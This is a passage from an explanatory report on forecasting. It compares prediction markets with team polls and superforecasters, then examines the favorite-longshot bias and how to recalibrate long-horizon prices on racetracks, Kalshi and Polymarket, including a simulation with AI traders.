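| Plain average of contestants | 0.217 |
| Averaged log-odds | 0.225 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although 210 games are too few to rule out a small advantage for the markets. Averaging log-odds did worse than the plain average because weaker contestants often answered 0 or 100 percent. Giving more weight to people with good past scores did not help, perhaps because one football season is too short to show who forecasts well.

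Polls did better than markets on geopolitical questions in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the tournament, ran both methods side by side. In an experiment published in 2017, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a poll or a market and collected forecasts on 261 events. Polls of people working in teams, with their answers weighted and extremized (moved closer to 0% or 100%), were significantly more accurate than the market. The polls were ahead when the outcome was still months away, and the two methods were roughly tied in the last few weeks.

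*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods using the same people, so neither could do better just by having better forecasters. The 535 participants traded in a play-money market and had to state a probability before placing each order. This produced both a market price and a set of stated beliefs for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date.

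| Forecast | Brier score (always saying 50% scores 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% of answers | 0.249 |
| Also weighting by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremizing by a factor of 2 | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the final poll forecast | 0.210 |

The simple average was much worse than the price. Discarding old answers provided about half of the total improvement over that average, weighting by past accuracy provided most of the rest, and extremizing added little. The final poll forecast beat the price, but not by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.15). The average of the price and the poll forecast did beat the price significantly (p = 0.004), so traders' answers contained information that was missing from the price.

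However, traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so the results do not show that the same people would have forecast as well without a market. The 2017 experiment is better evidence on that point because its polls and markets used separate groups.

### Better forecasters or a better method?

In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared markets and polls again on 136 questions in the tournament's final season. They tested each method with a large ordinary crowd and with a small group of superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2 percent of their group in an earlier season. The scores below use the same doubled scale as Dana and colleagues' scores.

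| Crowd | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (404 and 430 people) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 and 139 people) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters lowered the score by about 0.045, or 21 percent, a highly significant difference. Using a poll lowered it by only 0.015, which was not significant (p = 0.13). The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't, since the ordinary crowds were about equally well calibrated.

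Even two teams of superforecasters, 24 to 28 people in all, did better than 430 ordinary forecasters. A simple average of the two teams' forecasts scored about 0.176, while the ordinary forecasters' combined forecast scored 0.203 even with weighting and extremizing.

Part of the poll's small lead among superforecasters may have come from market prices that were too close to 50%. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the superforecasters' market prices by a factor of 1.32, estimated from earlier data, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. Extremizing did not improve the prices in Dana and colleagues' study, so only some markets may need this correction.

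Superforecasters in the poll could discuss questions with their teammates, while those in the market worked alone. Experienced superforecasters could choose between the methods, and 85 of 107 chose the poll. The comparison is therefore partly between teams and individuals, and between more and less experienced people.

This evidence suggests that a market is not always the best way to combine opinions, but it does not show that polls are generally better, because it comes mainly from play-money markets with a few hundred traders. A real-money market with millions of dollars at stake might attract better-informed people than either method did in the tournament.

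Large public prediction markets and polls both produce well-calibrated forecasts. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about one million questions on three markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and on Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But the study did not find that either method was more accurate on the same questions.

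### What each method needs

A market needs enough traders that someone is usually willing to take the other side of a trade. In the tournament's third season, researchers randomly assigned people to two kinds of play-money market. In one, participants traded with each other, as they do on Kalshi. In the other, they traded with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it after each purchase. For example, buying 100 contracts when the price was 50 percent raised it to about 60 percent.

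The automated market scored 0.211 on the doubled Brier scale, and the ordinary exchange scored 0.245. The exchange did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened. Atanasov and colleagues recommend avoiding an ordinary exchange when each question has about five or fewer ordinary forecasters. In a real-money market, though, someone has to fund the automated market maker, which can lose money to well-informed traders.

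Polls can work with far fewer people, but whoever runs one needs a record of past scores to decide how much weight to give each person's answers. In the final season, the most accurate person in the ordinary teams received about 16 times the weight of a typical member. Identifying the superforecasters took up to three seasons of about nine months each, with 85 to 147 questions per season. Needing such a record is a serious obstacle on subjects where answers take years to arrive, unless people can build one on related short-term questions.

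Scores in a poll are also a more reliable measure of skill than earnings in a market, where one large bet can determine a trader's rank. Among ordinary participants, ranks in successive seasons had a correlation of 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. But the two methods were equally good at identifying the best forecasters. The top traders did as well as the top poll forecasters when both groups later took part in the same poll.

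Polls and real-money markets reward forecasters differently. The Good Judgment Project gave its poll participants a flat reward for making at least 25 forecasts in a season, a gift certificate worth $150 in the first season and $250 in each later one, plus $100 for people who returned. It rewarded accuracy with rankings and superforecaster status. In a real-money market, losing traders can pay for the information that others bring, so a market on a popular subject may cost the organizer little. A market on an obscure subject will probably need a subsidy.

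Polls also need people to keep returning to update their answers, because old answers soon make the combined forecast less accurate. A market price can react to news as soon as one well-informed trader acts on it, even if nobody else has seen it. Organizations that already run a market can get some benefits of both methods by asking traders for a probability with each order, as Dana and colleagues did, and averaging the combined answers with the price.

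## Are unlikely outcomes overpriced, and why?

Bets on unlikely outcomes usually lose more per dollar than bets on likely ones, a pattern known as the favorite-longshot bias. The bias is large at racetracks but small, absent or reversed in several team sports. It also appears in prediction markets, where its size depends on the exchange and on how researchers average the contracts.

### The size of the bias at the racetrack

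The pattern first appeared in a 1949 study of American horse races. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) measured it across all 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001. Racetrack odds give the profit on a winning bet, so a $1 bet at 100/1 wins $100.

| Bet | Average return |
|---|---|
| The favorite in every race | −5.5% |
| Horses chosen at random | −23% |
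| Horses at 100/1 or longer | −61% |

A 61 percent loss at 100/1 means that the horse wins about 0.39 percent of the time, or once in 260 races. If the track takes about 20 percent of the pool, the odds imply a 0.8 percent chance of winning. Bettors overestimate the horse's chance by a factor of about two, but that is only 0.4 percentage points. At such long odds, a small error in probability can produce a large loss.

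Snowberg and Wolfers found a similar pattern in Australia and Britain. Simple betting strategies were not profitable, since even bets on extreme favorites lost money. Earlier studies had suggested that bettors turn to longshots in the last race of the day to win back their losses, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no significant difference between that race and the others in their larger dataset. The main exceptions come from Asia, where studies of about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan found no bias.

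### A taste for risk or a misjudged chance?

Economists have long debated two explanations. Bettors may know the true probabilities but accept a worse average return for a chance of a big win. Or they may only want to make money but overestimate small probabilities, as people often do in laboratory experiments.

Bets on a single winner can't show whether bettors like risk or misjudge probabilities, because any pattern of returns can be explained exactly by some taste for risk or by some set of misjudged probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at bets on combinations of horses. An exacta names the first two finishers in order, a quinella the first two in either order, and a trifecta the first three in order.

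Consider one horse at 4/1 and another at 9/1. Horses in this range all lose bettors about 18 percent on average. If the misjudgment theory is right, bettors price an exacta on these two horses one step at a time:

1. They act as if the 4/1 horse has a 1 in 5 chance of winning (20 percent) and the 9/1 horse a 1 in 10 chance (10 percent).
2. If the 4/1 horse wins, the others compete for second place, and the 9/1 horse's chance of finishing second is 10/(100 − 20), or 12.5 percent.
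3. The chance of both is 20 percent of 12.5 percent, which is 2.5 percent, or odds of 39/1.

The same steps give odds of 44/1 for the reverse order. The actual average odds on these exactas were 39/1 and 44/1.

The risk theory instead predicts shorter odds on the exacta, because bettors who like risk would accept a similarly poor return on a 39/1 exacta and a 39/1 horse. Snowberg and Wolfers compared each theory's predicted prices with the actual prices.

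| Bet | Number of bets | Average error: taste for risk | Average error: misjudged chances | Misjudgment theory closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34% | 28% | 58% of the time |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39% | 36% | 54% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57% | 71% |

The misjudgment theory did better on all three bets, although its errors were large. A second test used the relative prices of exactas and quinellas to predict which of the top two horses had finished first. Over about 60,000 races, the misjudgment theory's predictions were positively correlated with the results, while the risk theory's predictions were negatively correlated with them, meaning they tended to be wrong.

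This is good evidence against a simple taste for risk, but it doesn't prove that bettors hold mistaken beliefs. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that someone might know that an outcome has a 1 percent chance and still treat it as 2 percent when deciding what to buy. The test also assumes that bettors who misjudge chances consider each step of an exacta separately. If they judged the whole combination at once, both theories would predict the same prices.

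Two papers propose more specific reasons why longshots attract too much money. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) argues that some bettors believe the "morning line," the odds a track publishes to predict how the public will bet. *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect* argues that longshots are attractive mainly in comparison with the other bets on offer.

### How the bias could arise without mistakes

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias*, review seven explanations, several of which don't require anyone to misjudge a chance or enjoy risk.

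One explanation applies to pari-mutuel pools. In *Late Informed Betting and the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that well-informed people bet at the last minute to avoid revealing what they know, so they cannot see each other's bets. Suppose casual bettors have put $50 on each of two horses, and 100 informed bettors then add $1 each. Each informed bettor independently has a 75 percent chance of picking the winner. The winner will attract about $75 from them, bringing its total to $125 of the $200 pool and its implied probability to 62.5 percent. Anyone who saw that 75 of the 100 informed bettors had chosen the same horse would be almost certain that it would win, but by then betting has closed, so nobody can correct the price.

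A different problem for bookmakers is that insiders bet against them. A $100 bet from someone who already knows the winner costs a bookmaker $100 at even money and $2,000 at 20/1. *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Shin, 1992) showed when this threat leads bookmakers to overprice longshots more than favorites. *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (Shin, 1993) then used bookmakers' prices to infer the amount of insider betting. That method assumes the theory is correct, so it cannot test the theory.

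Insiders may matter less in this theory than they seem to. Ottaviani and Sørensen give a simplified version with a single bookmaker, in which the price of a $1 contract is

√(q/(1 − z))

where q is the chance of winning and z is the insiders' share of bettors' money. If there are no insiders, the price is √q, so a bettor gets back 71 cents per dollar on a 50 percent chance and only 22 cents on a 5 percent chance. Insiders raise both prices by the same proportion. The bias in this version therefore comes from the bookmaker's monopoly, and it disappears under perfect competition. It can return if the insiders' information is imperfect.

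*Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2024) shows that competing bookmakers can produce the bias even when bettors are right on average. The bookmaker's margin drives away more of the potential favorite backers than of the potential longshot backers. That leaves bookmakers with a riskier mix of bets, and if they dislike risk, they offer worse odds on longshots.

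Disagreement among bettors can be enough to make longshots overpriced. Suppose bettors' estimates of a favorite's chance of winning are spread evenly between 60 and 100 percent, and each bettor stakes the same amount on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price will settle at about 71 cents, because at that price about 71 percent of bettors think the favorite is worth more. If the middle estimate of 80 percent is correct, the favorite is underpriced by about 9 cents and the longshot is overpriced by the same amount. With Kelly stakes, as shown earlier, the price would be 80 cents, with no bias.

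Finally, fees can stop informed people from correcting a price. Suppose a track takes 15 percent of the pool in a two-horse race and the favorite has an 80 percent chance. Informed bettors will stop backing the favorite once its share of the pool reaches 68 percent, because they would then only break even. The other horse has a 20 percent chance but 32 percent of the money, so bets on it lose 47 percent on average. A single large bettor would stop sooner, even without a fee. In a $100 pool split evenly between two horses, someone who knows that one has a 75 percent chance makes the most money on average by betting $36.60 on it, which raises its share of the pool to only 63 percent.

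### What would tell the explanations apart?

All these explanations predict that bets on longshots will have lower average returns than bets on favorites, so finding the bias again in another set of races does little to show which explanation is right. They differ more in where they predict the bias will weaken or disappear.

| Explanation | Where the bias should weaken or disappear |
|---|---|
| Late informed betting | Markets where people see the price before they trade |
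| Bookmakers' fear of insiders | Pools and exchanges, which have no bookmaker |
| Disagreement | Events on which bettors mostly agree |
| Fees | Markets with low fees or none |
| Misjudged small chances | Bets in which both sides have a similar chance |

The bias appears both at American racetracks, which use betting pools, and in British racing, where the odds come from bookmakers. So neither late betting in pools nor bookmakers' fear of insiders can be its only cause.

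A better test compares two kinds of bet on the same event. Hegarty and Whelan's *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* does this for a large sample of European football matches. Odds on a home win, draw or away win had a strong favorite-longshot bias. Odds in the Asian handicap market, which gives the weaker team a head start in goals, produced efficient forecasts for the same matches. This fits the misjudgment theory, because a handicap leaves bettors few longshots to overestimate. But bookmakers also have less reason to fear longshot bets when there are few of them, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

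### The reversed bias in baseball and hockey

In some American sports, researchers have found the opposite pattern, in which underdogs are the better bet. Linda and Bill Woodland reported it in baseball in 1994. They added the 1990–99 seasons in *The Reverse Favourite–longshot Bias and Market Efficiency in Major League Baseball* (2003) and found the effect almost exactly as strong as before.

The baseball result is disputed. *Re-examining the betting market on Major League Baseball games* (Gandar, Zuber and colleagues, 2002) corrected the original study's estimates of the bookmakers' commission and its test statistics. With these corrections, the tests no longer rejected the hypothesis that the market was efficient. *Prospect Theory and the Favorite Long-Shot Bias in Baseball* (2023) examined 30,510 games from 2010 to 2022. It found the ordinary bias when one team had a much better recent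 scoring record than the other, and no significant bias in other games. However, it grouped games by the teams' scoring records instead of their odds, so its results may reflect how bettors use those records.

In hockey, the reversed bias was once large enough for bettors to profit from it. Woodland and Woodland found in *Market Efficiency and Profitable Wagering in the National Hockey League* that bettors overbet favorites between 1990 and 1996, when hockey betting was fairly new in Las Vegas. Their follow-up, *The Reverse Favorite-Longshot Bias in the National Hockey League* (2011), covered ten more seasons and found that the bias lasted for only three of them. Bettors or bookmakers had probably learned to correct it, which is much easier when the commission is 2 to 7 percent than when it is nearly 20 percent, as at a racetrack.

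The reversed bias also appears in football. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021) found it on a betting exchange before and during matches. The mispricing tended to grow after a surprise, such as a late goal by the weaker team.

These results are hard to explain if everyone simply overestimates small chances. Newall and Cortis (2021) suggest in *Are sports bettors biased toward longshots, favorites, or both?* that the average bettor has both biases. That would fit the NFL fans described earlier, who kept choosing favorites when underdogs were the better bet. But baseball and hockey underdogs often have a 35 or 40 percent chance of winning, so the reversed bias in those sports is weak evidence about events with a 5 percent chance.

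### Large losses on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues found a strong bias on Kalshi, even though two of the explanations should not apply to an exchange, which has no bookmaker and lets traders see the price before they accept it. They collected prices for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, taking one price a day for up to ten days before each market closed. Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent on average after fees, while those above 50 cents made a small profit.

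The underlying errors in probability were again small. Before fees, someone who buys 5-cent contracts that win 3 percent of the time loses 40 percent of their money on average. Someone who buys 95-cent contracts that win 98 percent of the time gains about 3 percent.

Some of the loss came from how the exchange worked. Kalshi contracts traded in whole cents, so a contract with a 0.2 percent chance could not cost less than 1 cent, and a buyer at that price would lose 80 percent on average. The fee was also a larger share of the price on cheap contracts. For takers, it was about 6.7 percent at 5 cents but less than 0.4 percent at 95 cents.

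Takers lost 31.5 percent per contract on average and makers lost 9.6 percent. Makers get better prices and paid no fees in this period, but they also lost money on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues could not reproduce that pattern with a model in which traders disagree but are right on average. In that model, makers earn their highest returns on cheap contracts because they trade with people who have more extreme opinions.

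The model fit the data once the researchers assumed that traders' average belief was about 9 percent of the way from the true chance toward 50 percent. The average trader would then estimate a 5 percent chance as about 9 percent. This supports the view that misjudgment is part of the cause, though a different model of how people trade might fit the data with less misjudgment.

The bias was present even in the fifth of markets with the most trading. Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why nobody had removed it:

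- Even the busiest tenth of markets had an average volume of only about $526,000.
- Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned only 2.6 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percent.
- Traders may not have known about the pattern.

If ignorance was the main reason unlikely outcomes were overpriced, publishing the results should help reduce the overpricing. Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that biases on these exchanges will decline.

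Bürgi and colleagues found some evidence that mispricing declined in 2025, but it may not have declined for cheap Yes contracts. The lines they fitted to prices imply that 5-cent Yes contracts won 3.4 percent of the time in 2024 and 3.3 percent in early 2025. Most of the improvement was in expensive Yes contracts. Those at 95 cents won about 98 percent of the time in 2024 and 95 percent in 2025, so their price had become almost exactly right.

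### Why the answer changes on Polymarket

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied the 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 that Akey and colleagues had assembled. They calculated what each purchase would have earned before fees if the buyer had held it until resolution.

Polymarket groups related contracts into events. The 2024 presidential election, for example, was one event with a separate contract for each candidate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe averaged the returns in three ways.

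| What counts equally | Purchases below 10 cents | Purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.4% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.8% |

Longshots lost money if each contract counted equally but made money if each event did. An invented example with two events shows how this can happen:

- A football match has one 5-cent contract, on the weaker team. Its true chance is 7 percent, so it returns 40 percent on average.
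- A film award has a favorite and nine outsiders at 5 cents each. Each outsider's true chance is 4 percent, so each loses 20 percent on average.

The average return over the ten cheap contracts is (40 − 9 × 20)/10, a loss of 14 percent. The average over the two events is (40 − 20)/2, a gain of 10 percent. Both calculations use the same prices and chances, but the first gives the award nine times the weight of the match, while the second weights them equally.

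On Polymarket, longshots did especially badly in events with more than 25 contracts, losing 34 percent per contract. They gained 40 percent per contract in events with two to five contracts, but returns did not change steadily with the number of contracts. The average return per dollar was lower than either of the other averages because people spent more on longshots in events where longshots did badly. The per-dollar average is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −47 to +8 percent.

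Even the 6.3 percent loss is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Near the end of the data, only contracts that finished quickly had known results, which could distort the average. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before the data ended, the average longshot contract gained 31 percent. There was still a loss per dollar, of 24 percent.

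Results also varied greatly by subject.

| Category | Resolved contracts | Longshot return per contract | Longshot return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 309,782 | +2% | +18% |
| Crypto | 205,078 | −15% | −13% |
| Politics | 24,297 | −16% | −46% |
| Weather | 18,743 | −25% | +25% |
| Finance | 15,147 | −3% | −72% |
| Culture | 14,484 | −26% | −19% |
| Tech | 3,656 | −21% | −19% |

The bias was clearest in crypto and politics. It did not appear in sports, where neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. This counts against the misjudgment theory, since sports made up more than half of all resolved contracts and a general human tendency should appear there. One possible reason for the bias's absence is that sports traders can compare Polymarket's prices with many bookmakers' odds, which is harder to do for an award or a product launch.

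The Polymarket data also weaken some of the other explanations:

- **Fees:** Longshots lost 5.2 percent per contract even in markets with no reported fee, so fees can't be the only cause.
- **Impatient buyers:** Takers lost 31 percent per contract on longshots and makers lost 3.5 percent. The cost of accepting someone else's price therefore explains much of the loss, but not all of it.
- **Inexperience:** Longshot buyers lost money per dollar at every level of experience. The most experienced fifth lost 22 percent.
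- **A taste for longshots:** The tenth of accounts that had most favored longshots in the past lost 22 percent on them in the following month, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. The losses were not limited to a small group of people who love long odds.

### How far to correct a 5-cent price

Someone who wants a forecast needs to know the error in the probability, which can be very different from the return. Suppose 1-cent contracts never win and 9-cent contracts win 11 percent of the time. Their returns are −100 and +22 percent, an average loss of 39 percent. But their prices are slightly too low on average, because the contracts cost an average of 5 cents and win an average of 5.5 percent of the time.

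Similarly, with each contract counted equally, Polymarket contracts below 10 cents won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, even though their average return was negative. Those bought at 4 to 10 cents won less often than implied, but by no more than about half a percentage point. The largest errors were in the middle of the price range, where contracts at 35 to 40 cents won about 6 points less often than implied and those at 60 to 65 cents won about 7 points more often.

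For a 5-cent contract, the Polymarket results suggest a probability of 4.5 to 5 percent, while the line fitted to Kalshi's full data suggests about 3.4 percent. Outside sports, 4 percent is a reasonable compromise. For sports contracts on Polymarket, there is no good reason to adjust the price. The Kalshi figure comes from the last ten days of trading, and the bias may be larger when more time remains.

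Before making even this small correction, a reader should remove any overround and check what kind of price the 5 cents is. If it is the asking price and the best bid is 3 cents, the midpoint is already 4 cents.

Correcting too much can be worse than not correcting at all. Buyers of cheap Kalshi contracts lost over 60 percent of their money on average, but that average includes many contracts at 1 or 2 cents, which lose far more than those at 5. Applying it to a 5 percent price would cut the forecast to 2 percent. If the true chance is 4 percent, that is further off than the original price.

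Moving from 5 to 4 percent hardly affects the accuracy of a single forecast. If 4 percent is right, the expected Brier score improves by only 0.0001, and by the formula given earlier, detecting that difference reliably would take about 12,000 independent events. The correction matters more when someone adds up many prices. If ten outsiders in a contest cost 5 cents each, the prices imply a 50 percent chance that one of them wins, and the correction lowers that to 40 percent.

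Nobody has enough results to estimate a separate correction for AI. Polymarket's Tech category, which probably includes most of its questions about AI companies, had only 3,656 resolved contracts, and many of those shared an event with other contracts.

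## Can a price be trusted months before the event?

Prices months before an event are informative, but they usually show the favorite-longshot bias, meaning they are too close to 50 percent. The error tends to shrink as the event approaches. Its size varies so much between subjects and exchanges that any correction can only be rough.

### Calibration by subject and horizon

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and horizon, Le estimated a calibration slope, the number by which a price's log-odds must be multiplied to match how often the events happened. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 percent, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

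| Subject | Kalshi, last 48 hours | Kalshi, 2 days to a week | Kalshi, a week to a month | Kalshi, over a month | Polymarket, over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.93–1.55 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| Sports | 0.90–1.10 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Crypto | 0.99–1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Finance | 0.82–1.07 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 | – |
| Weather | 0.69–0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 | – |
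| Entertainment | 0.81–1.02 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 | – |

Kalshi's sports prices needed almost no correction in the last week before an event but a large one more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, perhaps because traders overreacted to forecasts. Entertainment prices were about right even more than a month ahead, so trading far ahead of an event does not always bias prices.

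Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon on Kalshi and at most horizons on Polymarket. Le confirmed this without using slopes. Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid off about 89 percent of the time in politics, 78 percent in sports and 69 percent in weather.

### Recalibrating a price

Le's formula converts a price p into a recalibrated probability P:

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

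Here logit means log-odds and b is the calibration slope. The intercept, a, raises or lowers every probability for that subject and horizon. If a is zero, the calculation extremizes the price by a factor of b.

Two examples use the slope alone:

- **A political contract at 70 cents, a week before the result.** The log-odds are 0.85. Multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.55, or about 83 percent.
- **A sports contract at 10 cents, more than a month before the result.** The log-odds are −2.20. Multiplying by 1.74 gives −3.82, or about 2 percent.

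Both answers could be off by several percentage points. With Polymarket's slope of 1.34, the 10-cent sports contract has a 5 percent chance instead of 2. The political answer depends on how Le weighted the trades. For the slope of 1.83, Le counted a trade of 1,000 contracts 1,000 times as much as a trade of one. When Le weighted all trades equally, the slope for two days to a week before the result fell by 0.54, which would reduce the 83 percent to about 75.

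Le estimates that about half the variation in Kalshi's slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise. The slopes are much less precise than the number of trades suggests, because many trades depend on the same result. Kalshi's political data contain only 850 groups of related contracts, and one national swing in an election can decide many groups at once.

Leaving out the intercept can also cause large errors. In politics, the intercept's average size was about 0.2, enough to move the 83 percent to 79 or 85. Or suppose the favorite in a seven-team championship costs 40 cents and each of its six rivals costs 10 cents. With a slope of 1.74 and no intercept, the favorite's chance becomes 33 percent and each rival's becomes 2 percent. These add up to only 46 percent, although one of the teams must win.

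A better method for such an event is to raise each price to the power of the slope, then divide each result by their sum. This gives the favorite 65 percent and each rival about 6 percent, or 53 and 8 percent with a slope of 1.37. The favorite's chance now rises, as it should if the market has overpriced the longshots.

The formula also shouldn't be used for the longest odds, because Le excluded trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

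### Why few people correct a distant price

The main explanation is that a bet ties up money until the result is known. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents, resolves in two years and is certain to fail. Someone betting against it pays 95 cents for a No contract that will pay $1, a gain of 5.3 percent over two years, or about 2.6 percent a year. If the event has a 2 percent chance of happening, the expected gain falls to about 1.6 percent a year, and the bettor could also lose the full 95 cents.

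If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 5 cents, betting against it costs 95 cents and earns at most 5.3 percent. Two years ahead, a savings account paying 4 percent a year is a better choice. At that rate, even an impossible event could be priced as high as 7.5 cents before betting against it paid more than saving. With one month left, the 5.3 percent gain takes only a month, so many more people have a reason to correct the price.

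Betting on a longshot ties up much less money than betting against it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes this asymmetry, which Antweiler analyzed in 2012. If a contract costs 20 cents, someone who thinks it is 2 cents too cheap expects to earn 10 percent on their money. Someone who thinks it is 2 cents too expensive must pay 80 cents for a No contract and expects to earn only 2.5 percent. A long wait therefore discourages more sellers than buyers, and the price stays too high. For favorites, the same effect keeps the price too low.

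Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders would stay away. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and traders want an expected gain of at least 10 percent to make up for the wait. They will buy it only if they think the event has more than an 88 percent chance, and bet against it, at 20 cents, only if they think the chance is below 78 percent. A trader who puts the chance at 85 percent therefore does nothing, even though the contract looks 5 cents too cheap, but one who puts it at 77 percent still trades. If traders' beliefs cluster somewhat above 80 percent, more buyers than sellers drop out and the price falls toward 50 cents.

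A test of the theory used 1,787 markets from Intrade, an early prediction market, with more than 500,000 trades. Contracts at 20 cents paid off 15.3 percent of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid off 87.4 percent of the time. Prices were therefore too high for the unlikely events and too low for the likely ones, and this bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

The model fits less well at extreme prices. In the model, if savings accounts paid 5 percent, no one would trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents a year or more before the event. People on Intrade did trade at those prices, and the bias there was smaller than the model implies. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

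The interest lost while money is tied up in a contract also seems too small to explain the whole bias. Page and Clemen tested a rule on the later half of their markets that bought any contract priced above 50 cents and bet against any priced below 50. The average return was 9.55 percent. The rule stopped being profitable only for someone who discounted future money at about 25 percent a year, far more than a bank would pay in interest.

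But a skilled trader gives up more than bank interest by waiting. Someone who earns 2 percent per trade could make more than 10 percent from five short bets in a row. People who bet for fun also give up the chance to bet the same money again next week.

### Does paying interest solve the problem?

Prediction markets now pay interest on money in open bets. Kalshi began paying 4.05 percent a year on October 10, 2024. Its help page now lists a variable rate of 3.50 percent for customers with an average monthly balance of at least $250. Polymarket introduced a similar payment in September 2025, and Interactive Brokers pays 3.13 percent on the event contracts it offers.

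With 3.5 percent interest, someone who bets against the impossible event priced at 5 cents earns about 6 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent. That is more than a typical savings account pays, but less than the US stock market's average return of about 10 percent a year over the past century. The exchange pays interest on a contract's current value rather than its purchase price, so a bettor earns less interest if the contract's price falls.

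Maresca used simulated markets to test the effect of interest. In each market, ten AI traders run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had $10,000 apiece and some private information about an event. The event's true chance was always 5 or 95 percent, though the traders did not know this. They could also put their money in a safe investment or a risky one. Maresca ran 100 markets under each of four conditions.

| Time until the result | Interest on bets? | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market |
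|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the error by only 0.72 percentage points, while an extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6. Interest removed about 83 percent of the observed increase. It had a much larger effect on how much the traders invested than on the error, which could make long-term markets harder to manipulate.

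The small error suggests that lost investment returns cause only part of the bias in real markets. Maresca proposes that much of the apparent mispricing reflects uncertainty about distant events, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even forecasters who know little can be well calibrated. A more likely reason the AI traders showed less bias is that they did not gamble for fun and had no other bets to make with the same money.

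Evidence from real markets also suggests that interest may not be enough. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, and its long-term prices were still biased. On Polymarket, traders can sometimes bet against several candidates in an election without putting up the full amount for each, since only one can win. If tied-up money were the main problem, longshots should be less overpriced in those events. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot buyers lost 26 cents per dollar in events with this arrangement and 10 cents in events without it. The two groups contained different kinds of events, so the comparison does not show that the arrangement made prices worse.

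Nobody has yet measured how paying interest affects long-term prices in real markets. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market lasting more than about a year and a half had opened and resolved since Kalshi began paying interest. Le's Kalshi data start in 2021 and combine trades from before and after the change.

### Season-long sports bets

Season-long bets, such as which team will win a championship, show whether sports prices are accurate several months before the outcome. Page and Clemen's data included 1,064 sports markets that lasted 236 days on average. The average price was only 16 cents, as expected when several teams compete for the same title.

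Prices for sports and other non-political events were much better calibrated than political prices, and only slightly too close to 50 percent. In politics, 20-cent contracts paid off only 10.9 percent of the time and 80-cent contracts 92.8 percent. The bias appeared to be larger more than 100 days before the event in non-political markets too, but the estimates were imprecise.

Le's slope of 1.74 for Kalshi sports contracts suggests a much larger bias, but it may partly reflect which contracts exist so far ahead. A contract on a single game usually opens too late to trade more than a month before the result, so the contracts that trade that early are probably mostly season-long bets. To compare the same contracts over time, Le examined only those that had traded at every stage, from more than a month before the result to the last day. The sports slope in this group was 1.37 beyond a month,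 close to Polymarket's 1.34, and 0.89 on the last day.

A slope of about 1.35 is therefore a more reasonable estimate for season-long bets than 1.74. It would turn a 10-cent price into a chance of about 5 percent, before any adjustment to make all the teams' chances add up to 100 percent. Even this estimate depends on few independent results, because each league has only one champion a year.

### The last ten minutes of a game

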